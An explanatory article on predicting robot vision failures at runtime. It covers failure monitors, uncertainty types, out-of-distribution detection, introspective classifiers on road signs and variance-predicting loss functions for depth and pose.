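# Introspective perception and learned failure predictors for robot vision

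## What it means to predict a perception failure

Introspective perception is the part of robotics that deals with predicting, while a robot is running, when its vision is wrong. In a laboratory, an engineer can check a distance estimated from an image against the distance measured with a tape (the *ground truth*), but a working robot has no such measurement. Researchers therefore look for a quantity that the robot can compute when it has to act, and that tends to be high when the vision output is wrong and low when it is right.

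A robot that steers by camera repeats a loop many times a second. The camera takes an image, and a perception system turns it into a description of the surroundings, such as the position of a pedestrian or the distance to a wall. A controller uses the description to choose a speed and direction. The motors carry out the choice, and the robot's new position determines the next image. The *primary network* is the perception system whose output the robot acts on, even if that system is a classical algorithm with no neural network.

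In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues ran such a loop on a small drone in dense forest. The perception system computed a depth map from a single forward-facing camera. A planner then scored 78 candidate paths, each 5 m long, against the map, and the drone followed the best one. The planner treated the map as correct, so if the map left out a tree, a path through that tree could score as well as any other.

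Downstream software can test for a loose cable because the data stops arriving, but a wrong distance estimate has the same format as a correct one. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives the example of the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky.

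Some cars already carry software meant to detect when their perception is impaired. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system, relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead, and Tesla added a "degradation detection system" meant to warn the driver when poor visibility impairs the cameras. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of FSD in poor visibility in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In several of them, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla found that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA upgraded the investigation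 to an engineering analysis in March 2026, when the defect was still an allegation.

### Error and failure

A delivery robot that drives along pavements at walking pace might use a primary network to estimate, from one camera image, the distance to the nearest obstacle in its path. Its controller brakes when the estimate falls below 3 m. The *perception error* is the difference between the estimate and the true distance. If a bollard stands 2 m away and the network outputs 3.4 m, the error is 1.4 m and the robot does not brake.

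A *perception failure* is an error beyond a stated tolerance. The delivery robot's tolerance is 1 m, so its perception fails when $|\hat d - d| > 1$ m, where $d$ is the true distance and $\hat d$ is the estimate. More generally, *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) models the perception output as the true state combined with a random error whose distribution depends on the sensor reading. Prediction requires this dependence, because if errors were equally likely on every image, no score computed from the image could separate the bad outputs from the good ones.

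The tolerance depends on the task. Suppose the same robot is parked at its depot and uses the same network to report whether anything stands within 10 m of the loading door. An output of 3.4 m for a bollard at 2 m now gives the right answer, although the same error could have caused a collision on the pavement. Even for driving, a 1 m tolerance is crude because it ignores the direction of the error. An estimate 1.4 m too short counts as a failure just like one 1.4 m too long, even though it only makes the robot brake early.

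Daftry and colleagues tied their measure more closely to the task. They scored each image by the fraction of candidate paths that the camera-based map correctly sorted into collision-free and collision-prone, using a map from a stereo camera pair as ground truth. Depth errors that don't change any path's label don't affect this score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitor a detector that finds road users in laser scans. They count a scan as a failure if any road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car has no matching detection within 3 m, so a pedestrian placed 2.5 m from the true position still counts as detected. A monitor's results are hard to interpret without knowing this tolerance. When they varied it between 1 m and 4 m, their monitor was better at ranking failures above successes under the stricter settings, though its false alarms at a high detection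 rate hardly changed.

### Alarms, misses and false alarms

A *monitor* consists of a score and a threshold, and it raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. Each image then ends in one of four ways:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure** (error above 1 m) | detected failure | undetected failure |
| **Success** (error of 1 m or less) | false alarm | normal driving |

The *miss rate* is the share of failures that the monitor does not flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it does flag. Suppose the delivery robot processes 1,000 images and its network fails on 50. If the monitor flags 40 of the failures and 95 of the 950 successes, the miss rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Because failures are rare, even a 10% false-alarm rate means that 95 of the 135 alarms, or about 70%, are false.

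Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. At a 50% miss rate, the best monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built raised false alarms on 24% of the correct scans. That rose to 50% at a 20% miss rate and 76% at a 5% miss rate, so they present the monitor as one signal among several rather than as a safety mechanism on its own.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the robot responds. A delivery robot can slow down, stop, call a remote operator, or hand over to a simpler controller that works from a bumper or a laser rangefinder. Rabiee and Biswas add two milder responses: giving the doubtful output less weight when combining it with data from other sensors, and planning a route that avoids places where perception is likely to fail. A drone has to keep controlling its flight during an alarm. When the failure score used by Daftry and colleagues rose above 0.5, their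 drone moved sideways or vertically without rotating for three seconds, until the score improved. Rotation and bad exposure were known weaknesses of its vision system, so the manoeuvre was also a way of getting better images. (A score of 0.5 corresponds to a 50% chance of failure only if the score is calibrated.) In a formal safety argument, an alarm may also mean that a *perception contract*, a bound on error under which engineers have proved the control loop safe, no longer holds.

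An alarm also has to come in time. A monitor that flags every failure a moment before impact would have a miss rate of zero but prevent very little. At 30 m/s, a car covers 15 m in half a second. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla separately for the time from an obscurity coming into view to its recognition, from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. NHTSA adds that drivers in the nine crashes may not have been aware that conditions had impaired the system.

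### Where the score comes from

One way to get a score is to collect images, mark the ones on which the primary network failed, and train a second model, called a *failure predictor*, to tell the two groups apart. Daftry and colleagues fed single frames and the motion between frames into a convolutional network, and a separate classifier turned the resulting features into a score between 0 and 1. Computing this score did not involve the drone's depth algorithm. They argue that it may be possible to tell that an image is difficult even when it can't be interpreted correctly. For example, one can see that a photograph is blurred without being able to make out what it shows.

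The other way is to compute an *error proxy* from the primary network. The network can output a variance along with each distance, or engineers can train several copies and measure how much their answers disagree. This requires no labeled examples of failure, which take a lot of work to collect. However, the proxy must rise when the error rises, and neither method guarantees that.

Yatbaz and colleagues compared a trained monitor with a confidence proxy. The monitor uses the detector's internal activations, but it is a failure predictor because it was trained on labelled failures. The proxy was the detector's highest confidence score in each scan, with lower scores treated as higher risk. Given one failed and one successful scan at random, the proxy ranked the failed one as riskier only 43.6% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip, compared with 70.4% for the trained monitor. They suggest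 that scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, and hence at least one that the detector finds with high confidence. This proxy is crude and better ones exist, but the result shows that a confidence score can be higher when the detector has failed. A missed pedestrian may also produce no detection, and therefore no low confidence score.

### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

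Work on error proxies relies on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Kendall and Gal define *aleatoric uncertainty* as noise inherent in the observations. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about the model, and it "can be explained away given enough data". In a motion-blurred image taken at dusk, there may not be enough information to tell whether a dark patch is a bin 3 m away or a doorway at 6 m, and further training does not change the image. If the delivery robot's network was trained without any images of glass doors, adding some to the training data should help.

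Kendall and Gal show a street scene in which a network that labels every pixel failed to mark the footpath. The estimated epistemic uncertainty was high there, but the aleatoric uncertainty was not. They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. Both kinds matter for a monitor, since either can push the error past 1 m. But uncertainty is different from error, because a network can be very uncertain about a blank wall and still happen to output the right distance.

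The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Kendall and Gal use a featureless wall as an example of noise that varies from image to image, which they treat as aleatoric. Rabiee and Biswas list the depth of textureless objects under epistemic uncertainty, because a stereo algorithm assumes there is texture to match between two images. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes researchers for using the two terms for more than two concepts. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes keeping the terms but naming the resource each time, since uncertainty is reducible only with respect to something one is allowed to change. For example, adding a laser rangefinder would resolve the uncertainty about the wall's distance, but taking more photographs might not.

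Young (2026) proves the complaint correct in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The proof uses two kinds of input, A and B. All the training examples are of kind A, and their labels are coin flips. Every input of kind B has the same label, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and nothing about kind A reveals which. A model therefore has exactly one bit of uncertainty about the label of a B input. All of it is epistemic rather than noise, because knowing the shared label would remove it. Further examples of kind A never reduce this uncertainty, but a single example of kind B removes it completely. So uncertainty can be epistemic without being reducible by more of the same data. For the delivery robot, another year of driving on dry pavements may leave the network just as uncertain about wet ones.

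### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Predicting a perception failure means predicting when the network's output will be wrong. This is not the same as *out-of-distribution detection*, which flags inputs that differ from the training data. Suppose the delivery robot meets a person in a dinosaur costume 6 m away. The image is unlike anything in training, but the network outputs 6.2 m, which is fine. The next morning, in clear weather on a familiar street, the network overlooks a thin chain 3 m ahead and outputs 7 m. The robot drives into the chain, even though nothing about the image is unusual.

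Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found both cases in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network correctly classified a heavily overexposed photograph of a cat, but classified an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship. They also point out that there is no clear line between usual and unusual images. Brightening the test images by a factor of two lowered the network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, and it is hard to say whether such images are still ordinary.

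They then tested how much a flawless detector of unusual images would help, simulating one from the known source of each image. In 18 experiments, the unusual images showed classes of object absent from training. In at least half of these, the flawless detector let through more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. It did worse when the unusual images were brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated. Rabiee and Biswas give a reason to expect such missed errors, which is that a detector of unfamiliar scenes does not capture noise in familiar ones. These findings support the standard in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) that a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, however unusual the input.

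Checking for unusual inputs can still catch some failures. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach the system was designed for. Another compared simple image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third compared the network's internal activations with those from correct detections. The network failed on 20% of 2,212 test images, and each monitor alone caught between a fifth and a quarter of the failures. The activation monitor raised fewer than half as many false alarms as either of the others. Together, the three monitors still missed 52% of the failures and flagged 39% of the correct outputs.

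The results were different on artificially corrupted images. Under the mildest random noise, the image-property monitor rejected almost every image, including the two thirds that the network processed correctly. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of the images. The image-property monitor caught all of those failures, while the activation monitor caught about 6%. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out plainly abnormal images first, then using a monitor that examines the network itself to detect wrong outputs on the remaining images.

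## Introspective classifiers before deep learning

Daftry and colleagues credit Morris with bringing the word *introspection* into robotics. Morris applied it to robots that explore mines and tunnels in *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (2007). These robots monitored their own operating state so they could respond when hardware failed or a software assumption proved false. Grimmett, Paul and colleagues applied the word to vision in *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013). They wanted a classifier that is confident when it is right and highly uncertain when it is wrong.

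A *classifier* assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes and gives each class a probability. In one example, a patch of a Paris street scene contains a traffic light, but all five classifiers under test labelled it as background. Two were considerably uncertain and three were confident. A car acting on a confident answer would have no reason to slow down. Here the classifier is the primary network, and its uncertainty is the error proxy.

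Roboticists usually compared classifiers by *precision*, the share of reported objects that are real, and *recall*, the share of real objects that the classifier reports. Both depend only on whether each probability is above a threshold, so a mistake made with a probability of 51% counts the same as one made with 99.9%.

### One model or an average of many

Training data rarely single out one classifier. Picture each image as a point on a sheet of paper, with stop signs clustered on the left and another kind of sign on the right. Many straight lines separate the two clusters. A *support vector machine* (SVM) picks the line that leaves the widest margin on both sides. It scores a new image by its distance from the line, and a fitted S-shaped curve turns the score into a probability. *LogitBoost* adds up the weighted outputs of many small decision trees, but it also ends with one boundary and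 one curve. In both cases, the prediction for an input $x$ rests on a single model $\hat m$ chosen with the training data $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx p(y \mid \hat m, x).$$

The alternative is to keep every model that fits the data and average their predictions, weighting each model by how plausible the data make it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid m, x)\, p(m \mid D)\, dm.$$

Suppose four lines separate the clusters equally well. For a new point in the middle of the stop signs, all four give a 95% probability of "stop", so their average is also 95%. The lines fan out far above both clusters, so for a point there, two give 95% and two give 5%. The average is then 50%, while an SVM using only one of the lines would still assign 95% to one class or the other.

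A *Gaussian process classifier* does this averaging over a whole distribution of functions. Its drawback is cost, since it stores a table with an entry for every pair of training images. The *informative vector machine* is a cheaper version that keeps only the most informative part of the training set, 40% of it in the main experiments. A *random forest* lies between a single model and a full average. It trains several hundred decision trees on random subsets of the data and outputs the fraction that vote for a class, so it averages over a sample of models and gives each the same weight. (Ensembles of neural networks later applied the same idea to deep learning.)

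### Acting on a class probability

To compare classifiers, Grimmett and colleagues needed a single number for uncertainty. They used *normalised entropy*, which for $c$ classes is

$$H_N = -\sum_{i=1}^{c} p(C_i \mid x)\, \log_c p(C_i \mid x).$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, it is 0.47 when one class has a probability of 90% and 0.08 when one has a probability of 99%.

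A robot also has to turn the probability into an action. Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, the longer journal paper of 2016, use the standard rule from decision theory. Each action $a$ has a loss $L(a, C_i)$ in each possible state of the world, and the robot picks the action with the lowest expected loss:

$$L(a) = \sum_i L(a, C_i)\, p(C_i).$$

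Suppose the delivery robot must choose between stopping and going, and the classifier gives a probability $p$ that a pedestrian is in the way. An unnecessary stop costs 1, hitting a pedestrian costs $K$, and correct decisions cost nothing. Stopping then has an expected loss of $1-p$ and going has an expected loss of $Kp$, so the robot goes only if

$$p < \frac{1}{1+K}.$$

The limit is 50% with equal costs, 25% with $K=3$, and about 1% with $K=100$. If the classifier overlooks a real pedestrian but gives $p=0.2$, then with $K=100$ the expected loss is 20 for going and 0.8 for stopping, so the robot stops despite the mistake. If it gives $p=0.001$, the expected loss is 0.1 for going and about 1 for stopping, so the robot drives on. A higher collision cost therefore protects pedestrians only if the classifier makes its mistakes with low confidence.

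The costs depend on the application. Grimmett and colleagues point out that they are reversed for automatic emergency braking, because a needless emergency stop is dangerous, while a missed chance to brake still leaves the driver in control. They advise engineers to set the costs honestly and let the rule determine the threshold, rather than adjust the costs until the robot behaves as desired. That advice assumes the probabilities are meaningful.

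### Road signs missing from the training data

The main test of introspection used German road signs. In the journal version, Grimmett and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell stop signs from "lorries prohibited" signs, using 200 images of each. On another 400 images of the same two signs, every classifier had perfect precision and recall, so the usual measures did not separate them.

They then showed the classifiers five kinds of sign absent from training: roadworks ahead, keep left, 70 km/h, yield and right ahead. Neither available answer is correct for these signs, so the best response is high uncertainty. They repeated the experiment 40 times for each unseen sign, with fresh samples of images and features. The table gives the mean normalised entropy for one unseen sign, and the lowest and highest means across all five.

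| Classifier | Prediction from | One unseen sign | All five signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogitBoost | one model | 0.02 | 0.01–0.06 |
| Linear SVM | one model | 0.66 | 0.18–0.71 |
| Non-linear SVM | one model | 0.48 | 0.41–0.64 |
| Random forest | 500 trees | 0.76 | 0.39–0.90 |
| Linear Gaussian process | weighted average | 0.78 | 0.57–0.93 |
| Non-linear Gaussian process | weighted average | 0.75 | 0.55–0.93 |
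| Informative vector machine | weighted average | 0.78 | 0.54–0.93 |

An entropy of 0.02 corresponds to a probability of about 99.8%, so LogitBoost was almost certain in classifying signs that belonged to none of its classes. An entropy of 0.78 corresponds to about 77%. The Gaussian process classifiers and the informative vector machine were more uncertain than both SVMs on every unseen sign, but the random forest's mean entropy on one sign was 0.39, slightly below the non-linear SVM's 0.41.

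The results were less consistent in the 2013 version of the test, where averaging over models did not always produce more uncertainty. The linear Gaussian process was more confident than the non-linear SVM on three of the five unseen signs. On one sign, even the non-linear Gaussian process had a mean entropy of only 0.26, the same as the non-linear SVM.

### Unfamiliar inputs that lie close to the training data

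Much depends on the *kernel*, the function that measures how similar two inputs are. The non-linear classifiers used the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2l^2}\right),$$

which falls towards zero as the distance between $x$ and $x'$ grows beyond a length scale $l$. Far from every training image, all the similarities are close to zero. A Gaussian process then falls back on its starting assumption, which normally gives each of two classes a probability of 50%. An SVM with the same kernel falls back on a constant, and its curve turns that constant into the same probability for every distant input. This fits the 2013 results, in which the non-linear SVM's mean entropy stayed between 0.25 and 0.34 on all five unseen signs.

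With a linear kernel, the average of a Gaussian process's underlying functions and the spread among them both grow in proportion to the distance as an input moves away from the training data in a given direction. The probability therefore settles at a value that depends on the direction and may be far from 50%.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use a thought experiment to show that averaging over models is not enough to reveal unfamiliar inputs. The only two candidate models, $g$ and $h$, disagree on every possible input. A few observations generated by $g$ rule out $h$, which leaves no uncertainty about the model, even for inputs nothing like the observations. For averaging to reveal unfamiliar inputs, the models that remain plausible after training must agree on familiar inputs and disagree elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning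 found that the squared exponential kernel has this effect, but that the kernels corresponding to very wide neural networks of common designs often do not. In a related example from *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), the training points formed two concentric rings. Of the methods compared, only a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel had high uncertainty both in the centre and in the gap between the rings.

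Even a suitable kernel helps only if unfamiliar inputs lie far from the training data, and Grimmett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this for a new class of object. Among their unseen road signs, for example, the classifiers were most confident about the 70 km/h sign. The paper attributes this to its similarity to the "lorries prohibited" sign, which is also round with a red border.

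The features a neural network learns can also fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each image by the distance between its internal features and those of the training classes. A dog scored as more unfamiliar than an image from a training class only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based methods easily detect inputs that are very different from the training classes but do poorly on those that resemble them. For a car, the similar inputs can matter most, because a sign that resembles a familiar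 one may require a different action.

More training data can also make averaging less useful. With more data, fewer models remain plausible, and they disagree less even on unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues averaged over the last layer of a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, its ability to detect other objects fell towards that of a single model as they added training images. The two road-sign experiments are consistent with this, since the linear Gaussian process was less uncertain when it had more training images. Its mean entropies were 0.16 to 0.81 in 2013, with 800 images, and 0.57 to 0.93 in 2016, with 400. Other details of the experiments also changed, so the number of images may not be the reason.

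### What a missed object costs

The road-sign test uses inputs for which every answer is wrong. More often, a robot has to find one kind of object against a varied background, and its classifier is usually right. Grimmett and colleagues tested this more common case with traffic lights in Paris, pedestrians, and cars in a German city. They used small training sets of 200 to 250 objects and 500 background patches to bring out rare and serious mistakes. The test sets ranged from 3,500 patches for traffic lights to 24,000 for pedestrians.

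The SVMs and Gaussian process classifiers had similar precision and recall. The Gaussian process classifiers were less confident in their mistakes but also in many of their correct answers, so a given confidence threshold would produce fewer undetected failures but more false alarms.

Grimmett and colleagues call the random forest underconfident. On traffic lights it had perfect precision and found 90% of the lights, yet its probabilities were rarely far from 50%. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), quoted in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, offers an explanation. If an image certainly shows background, the correct probability of a pedestrian is 0, so any tree that errs can only raise the forest's average. If 60 of 500 trees wrongly vote for a pedestrian, the forest outputs 12%, and at $K=100$ the robot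 would stop for that patch of background.

Such underconfidence can be corrected. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that random forests, boosted trees and SVMs gave the best probabilities of the methods they compared after a further step corrected the outputs. According to Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, a forest with well-chosen settings performs at least as well as the leading correction methods. Grimmett and colleagues used off-the-shelf implementations, so their result may be due more to the settings of those implementations than to forests in general.

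To test how the probabilities affected decisions, they applied the stop-or-go rule while raising the penalty for a missed object from 1 to 10 million and keeping the penalty for a false alarm at 1. In the original paper, the SVMs' penalties rose rapidly because they confidently missed objects. The paper concluded that averaging over models leads to better decisions and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents.

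The authors later withdrew that conclusion in a correction. A limit in the software that fitted the SVMs' probability curves kept the SVMs from outputting any probability between about 0.000001 and 0.0025, and some values that belonged in this gap came out below 0.000001. At a cost ratio of 10,000, the robot should stop when the probability of a pedestrian is above about 0.0001. A probability of 0.001 should therefore make it stop, but the fault could lower the output to below 0.000001, and the robot could then hit the pedestrian.

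With the fault removed, the SVMs made better decisions, especially the non-linear one. The linear SVM still made some very high-penalty mistakes, and in additional runs the linear Gaussian process made catastrophic ones on the car images. The random forest avoided high-penalty misses only by being uncertain about every decision. On all three data sets, the classifiers that average over models were still more uncertain when they made mistakes, but according to the correction, these differences "do not seem to make a tangible difference in decision making".

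The correction also simulated two idealised classifiers, each wrong 25% of the time. One was equally likely to be wrong at every confidence level, and the other was wrong only when its confidence was near 50%. The second had an equal or lower total cost at every cost ratio. Introspection would therefore be valuable if a classifier had enough of it, but none of the seven did. The highest cost ratios also require very small probabilities to be accurate. When a miss costs 10 million times as much as a false alarm, the robot should go only if the probability of an object is below about one in 10 million. A test on 24,000 images cannot show whether such a probability is accurate.

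### Choosing which images to label

Self-driving cars often rely on maps of traffic lights and road signs, and people used to make these maps by hand. In *Driven Learning for Driving* (2013), Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues reduced this work by asking a person to label only the image patches where the classifier's output was most uncertain, as measured by normalised entropy.

The researchers first tested whether an informative vector machine chose more useful patches than an SVM. Both started with the same 200 traffic lights and 200 background patches. Each then selected up to 50 of 1,000 new patches for labelling, all with an entropy above 0.97. The researchers trained a new classifier of each type on each enlarged set. Over 100 repetitions, both types had better precision and recall with the patches chosen by the informative vector machine. Since the SVM benefited too, the advantage came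 at least partly from the choice of patches.

In a longer experiment with 11 rounds of training and labelling, the informative vector machine started behind the SVM, overtook it by the third round and stayed ahead. For both classifiers, choosing new training patches by entropy worked better than choosing them at random. Capping the training set at 550 patches by discarding the least informative ones did not reduce performance on this data set.

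In a separate test on 11,000 patches, the classifier was rarely wrong when its uncertainty was low. Among the answers with an entropy below 0.5, about 6,000 were correct and fewer than ten were wrong. Those few errors matter for labelling as well as for driving, because a traffic light that the classifier confidently labels as background is never sent to the person who could correct it. An Oxford doctoral thesis, *Predicting and improving perception performance for robotics applications*, later applied Grimmett's notion of introspection to neural networks, including the object detector Faster R-CNN.

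## Predicted variance as an error bound for depth and pose

A network that estimates distance normally outputs a single number, without the probability that a classifier attaches to each answer. One remedy is a second output that estimates the likely size of the error. The delivery robot's network might output 3.4 m for both a brick wall in daylight and a glass door, but with a standard deviation of 0.2 m for the wall and 1.5 m for the door.

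The layers that produce the second output are called a *heteroscedastic head*, or variance head, because statisticians call noise *heteroscedastic* when its size varies from input to input. The head adds almost no computation. Training it is difficult because data sets contain true distances but not correct standard deviations.

### A loss that needs no labels for the variance

Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, found a way around the missing labels. They assumed that the true value $d$ follows a Gaussian distribution around the network's estimate $\hat d(x)$, with a variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$ that depends on the input:

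$$p(d \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\hat\sigma^2(x)}}\exp\left(-\frac{(d-\hat d(x))^2}{2\hat\sigma^2(x)}\right).$$

Training then looks for the weights that make the observed values most probable. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and dropping the constant gives the *Gaussian negative log-likelihood*, the loss for one example:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(d-\hat d)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\hat\sigma^2.$$

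The first term is the squared error divided by the variance, so the network can shrink it on a hard input by raising the variance. The second term grows with the variance, which penalizes the network for raising it on every input. The table shows the loss for a small and a large error.

| Predicted standard deviation | Loss for a 0.1 m error | Loss for a 2 m error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | −1.8 | 197.7 |
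| 0.4 m | −0.9 | 11.6 |
| 2 m | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 m | 2.3 | 2.3 |

For a given error, the loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the size of the error. The network can't predict the size of its error on each image exactly, so for a group of images it can't distinguish, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals their mean squared error.

Kendall and Gal brought this loss to deep networks for vision. Their network outputs the logarithm of the variance, $s = \ln\hat\sigma^2$, which turns the loss into

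$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}(d-\hat d)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s.$$

This form avoids dividing by zero, and any value of $s$ gives a positive variance. In their experiments they replaced the squared error with the absolute error, which corresponds to a Laplace distribution. On Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with laser-measured depths, adding the variance output lowered the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, though the root-mean-square error stayed at about 3.9 m. The predicted variance was higher for distant points, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another, all of which are common trouble spots for depth from a single image. (Object detectors use similar losses for the edges of bounding boxes.)

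### Hard inputs lose influence during training

The same division by the variance causes a training fault. Training adjusts the estimate in proportion to the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\hat d} = \frac{\hat d - d}{\hat\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot's network is wrong by 0.1 m on a brick wall and by 2 m on a thin chain, and its predicted standard deviations match those errors. Dividing each error by its variance gives a gradient of 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the wall and 2/4 = 0.5 for the chain. The wall therefore has 20 times as much influence on the estimate, although its error is much smaller. An ordinary squared-error loss would reverse this ratio.

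Nix and Weigend warned that inputs with large errors early in training look like noisy inputs, so the network then learns little from them. They avoided this by training in three phases. First, they fitted the estimate alone on half the data, using the squared error. Next, they froze the estimate and fitted the variance on the other half. Finally, they split the data again and trained everything together on the full loss.

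Later work often skipped these phases. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* how learning both outputs at once can fail. They trained a network to fit a simple sine wave with very little noise. With the squared error, it reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, it still fitted the wave badly after 10 million. The network first found roughly the best straight line and set its variance to match the leftover error. As it then began to fit one part of the wave, the variance there shrank, which gave that part still more weight. In effect, training sampled points from the badly fitted part about a hundredth as often as uniform sampling would have.

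Their correction, *β-NLL*, multiplies the loss for each example by $\hat\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient on the estimate becomes

$$\frac{\hat d - d}{\hat\sigma^{2-2\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta=1$ gives the same gradient on the estimate as the squared error. At $\beta=0.5$, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point, the wall and the chain both have a gradient of 1.

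When predicting how an object slides when pushed, this setting cut the root-mean-square error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. The examples that the original loss had neglected were the most important ones because they captured the physical interactions. The gain was much smaller for depth in indoor photographs, where the error fell from 0.3854 to 0.3789, and training with plain squared error did slightly better, at 0.3776. The log-likelihood, which also scores the variance, worsened from −4.52 to −7.50. A loss that improves the predicted distances may therefore not improve the variances a monitor would use.

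Down-weighting helps when the data are noisy, but the loss also down-weights images that the network has not learned yet. This problem is still being researched. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) rederives the same suppressed update and calls it "optimization laziness", and *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses another remedy, in which the network outputs $\hat d/\hat\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\hat\sigma^2)$ instead of the estimate and variance.

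A different fault makes the variance too small. As *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) explains, a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, including the noise. The training errors then approach zero, and so does the variance, even though errors on new images remain large. The paper proposes fitting the variance on data not used to fit the estimate, as Nix and Weigend did in their second phase.

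### From a variance to a covariance matrix

A robot's *pose* is its position and orientation, which together take six numbers. Engineers usually write a pose error as three distances and three small rotation angles. Its spread is a *covariance matrix* $\Sigma$, with the six variances on the diagonal and the 15 covariances between pairs of errors elsewhere. For an error vector $e$, the loss becomes

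$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma|.$$

Russell and Reale (2019), in *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, build the covariance matrix from unrestricted network outputs. An exponential makes each variance positive, and a hyperbolic tangent keeps each correlation between −1 and 1. This encourages a valid matrix but does not guarantee one, because it still allows impossible combinations, such as three errors that are all strongly negatively correlated with each other. It is simpler to predict only the diagonal, as the inertial system TLIO does, according to *EqNIO* (2024).

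Leaving out the covariances can distort the error estimate considerably. Suppose a camera sees a post that is half as far to the side as it is ahead, and the only error is in depth, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. Each metre of depth error also moves the estimated position half a metre sideways, so the whole error lies along the line of sight, with a standard deviation of 0.45 m. A diagonal matrix with the same variances understates that standard deviation as 0.37 m and adds one of 0.25 m across the line of sight, where there is no error.

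Robots mostly use these matrices to combine measurements. A *Kalman filter* gives less weight to measurements with higher variance. If wheel sensors put an obstacle at 5 m with a variance of 0.16 m², and the camera puts it at 4 m with a variance of 0.04 m², the camera gets 80% of the weight and the combined estimate is 4.2 m. If the camera's variance is 0.64 m² instead, it gets 20% and the estimate is 4.8 m. Many systems assume the same variance for every image. Russell and Reale consider this risky for neural networks because the networks' errors can change suddenly.

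Russell and Reale also train the covariance through the filter, adjusting it to make the filter's final estimate accurate. This can compensate for weaknesses elsewhere in the filter, but the covariance may then no longer match the camera's own error, so it is less suitable for a monitor.

### Learned covariances in visual odometry

*Visual odometry* estimates how a camera has moved by comparing successive images. A reflection or a passing cyclist can cause errors in the estimate, because the method relies on the scene being still and looking much the same in both images.

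*D3VO* (Yang, von Stumberg and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to predict depth from one image by using that depth to reconstruct neighbouring images. The network also estimates how badly each pixel's brightness will match in the reconstruction. This uncertainty is high on car windows, moving objects and object edges, and the odometry gives such pixels less weight. On the KITTI driving data, adding the uncertainty lowered the depth error from 4.75 m to 4.53 m and the odometry's translation error from 0.88% to 0.84%.

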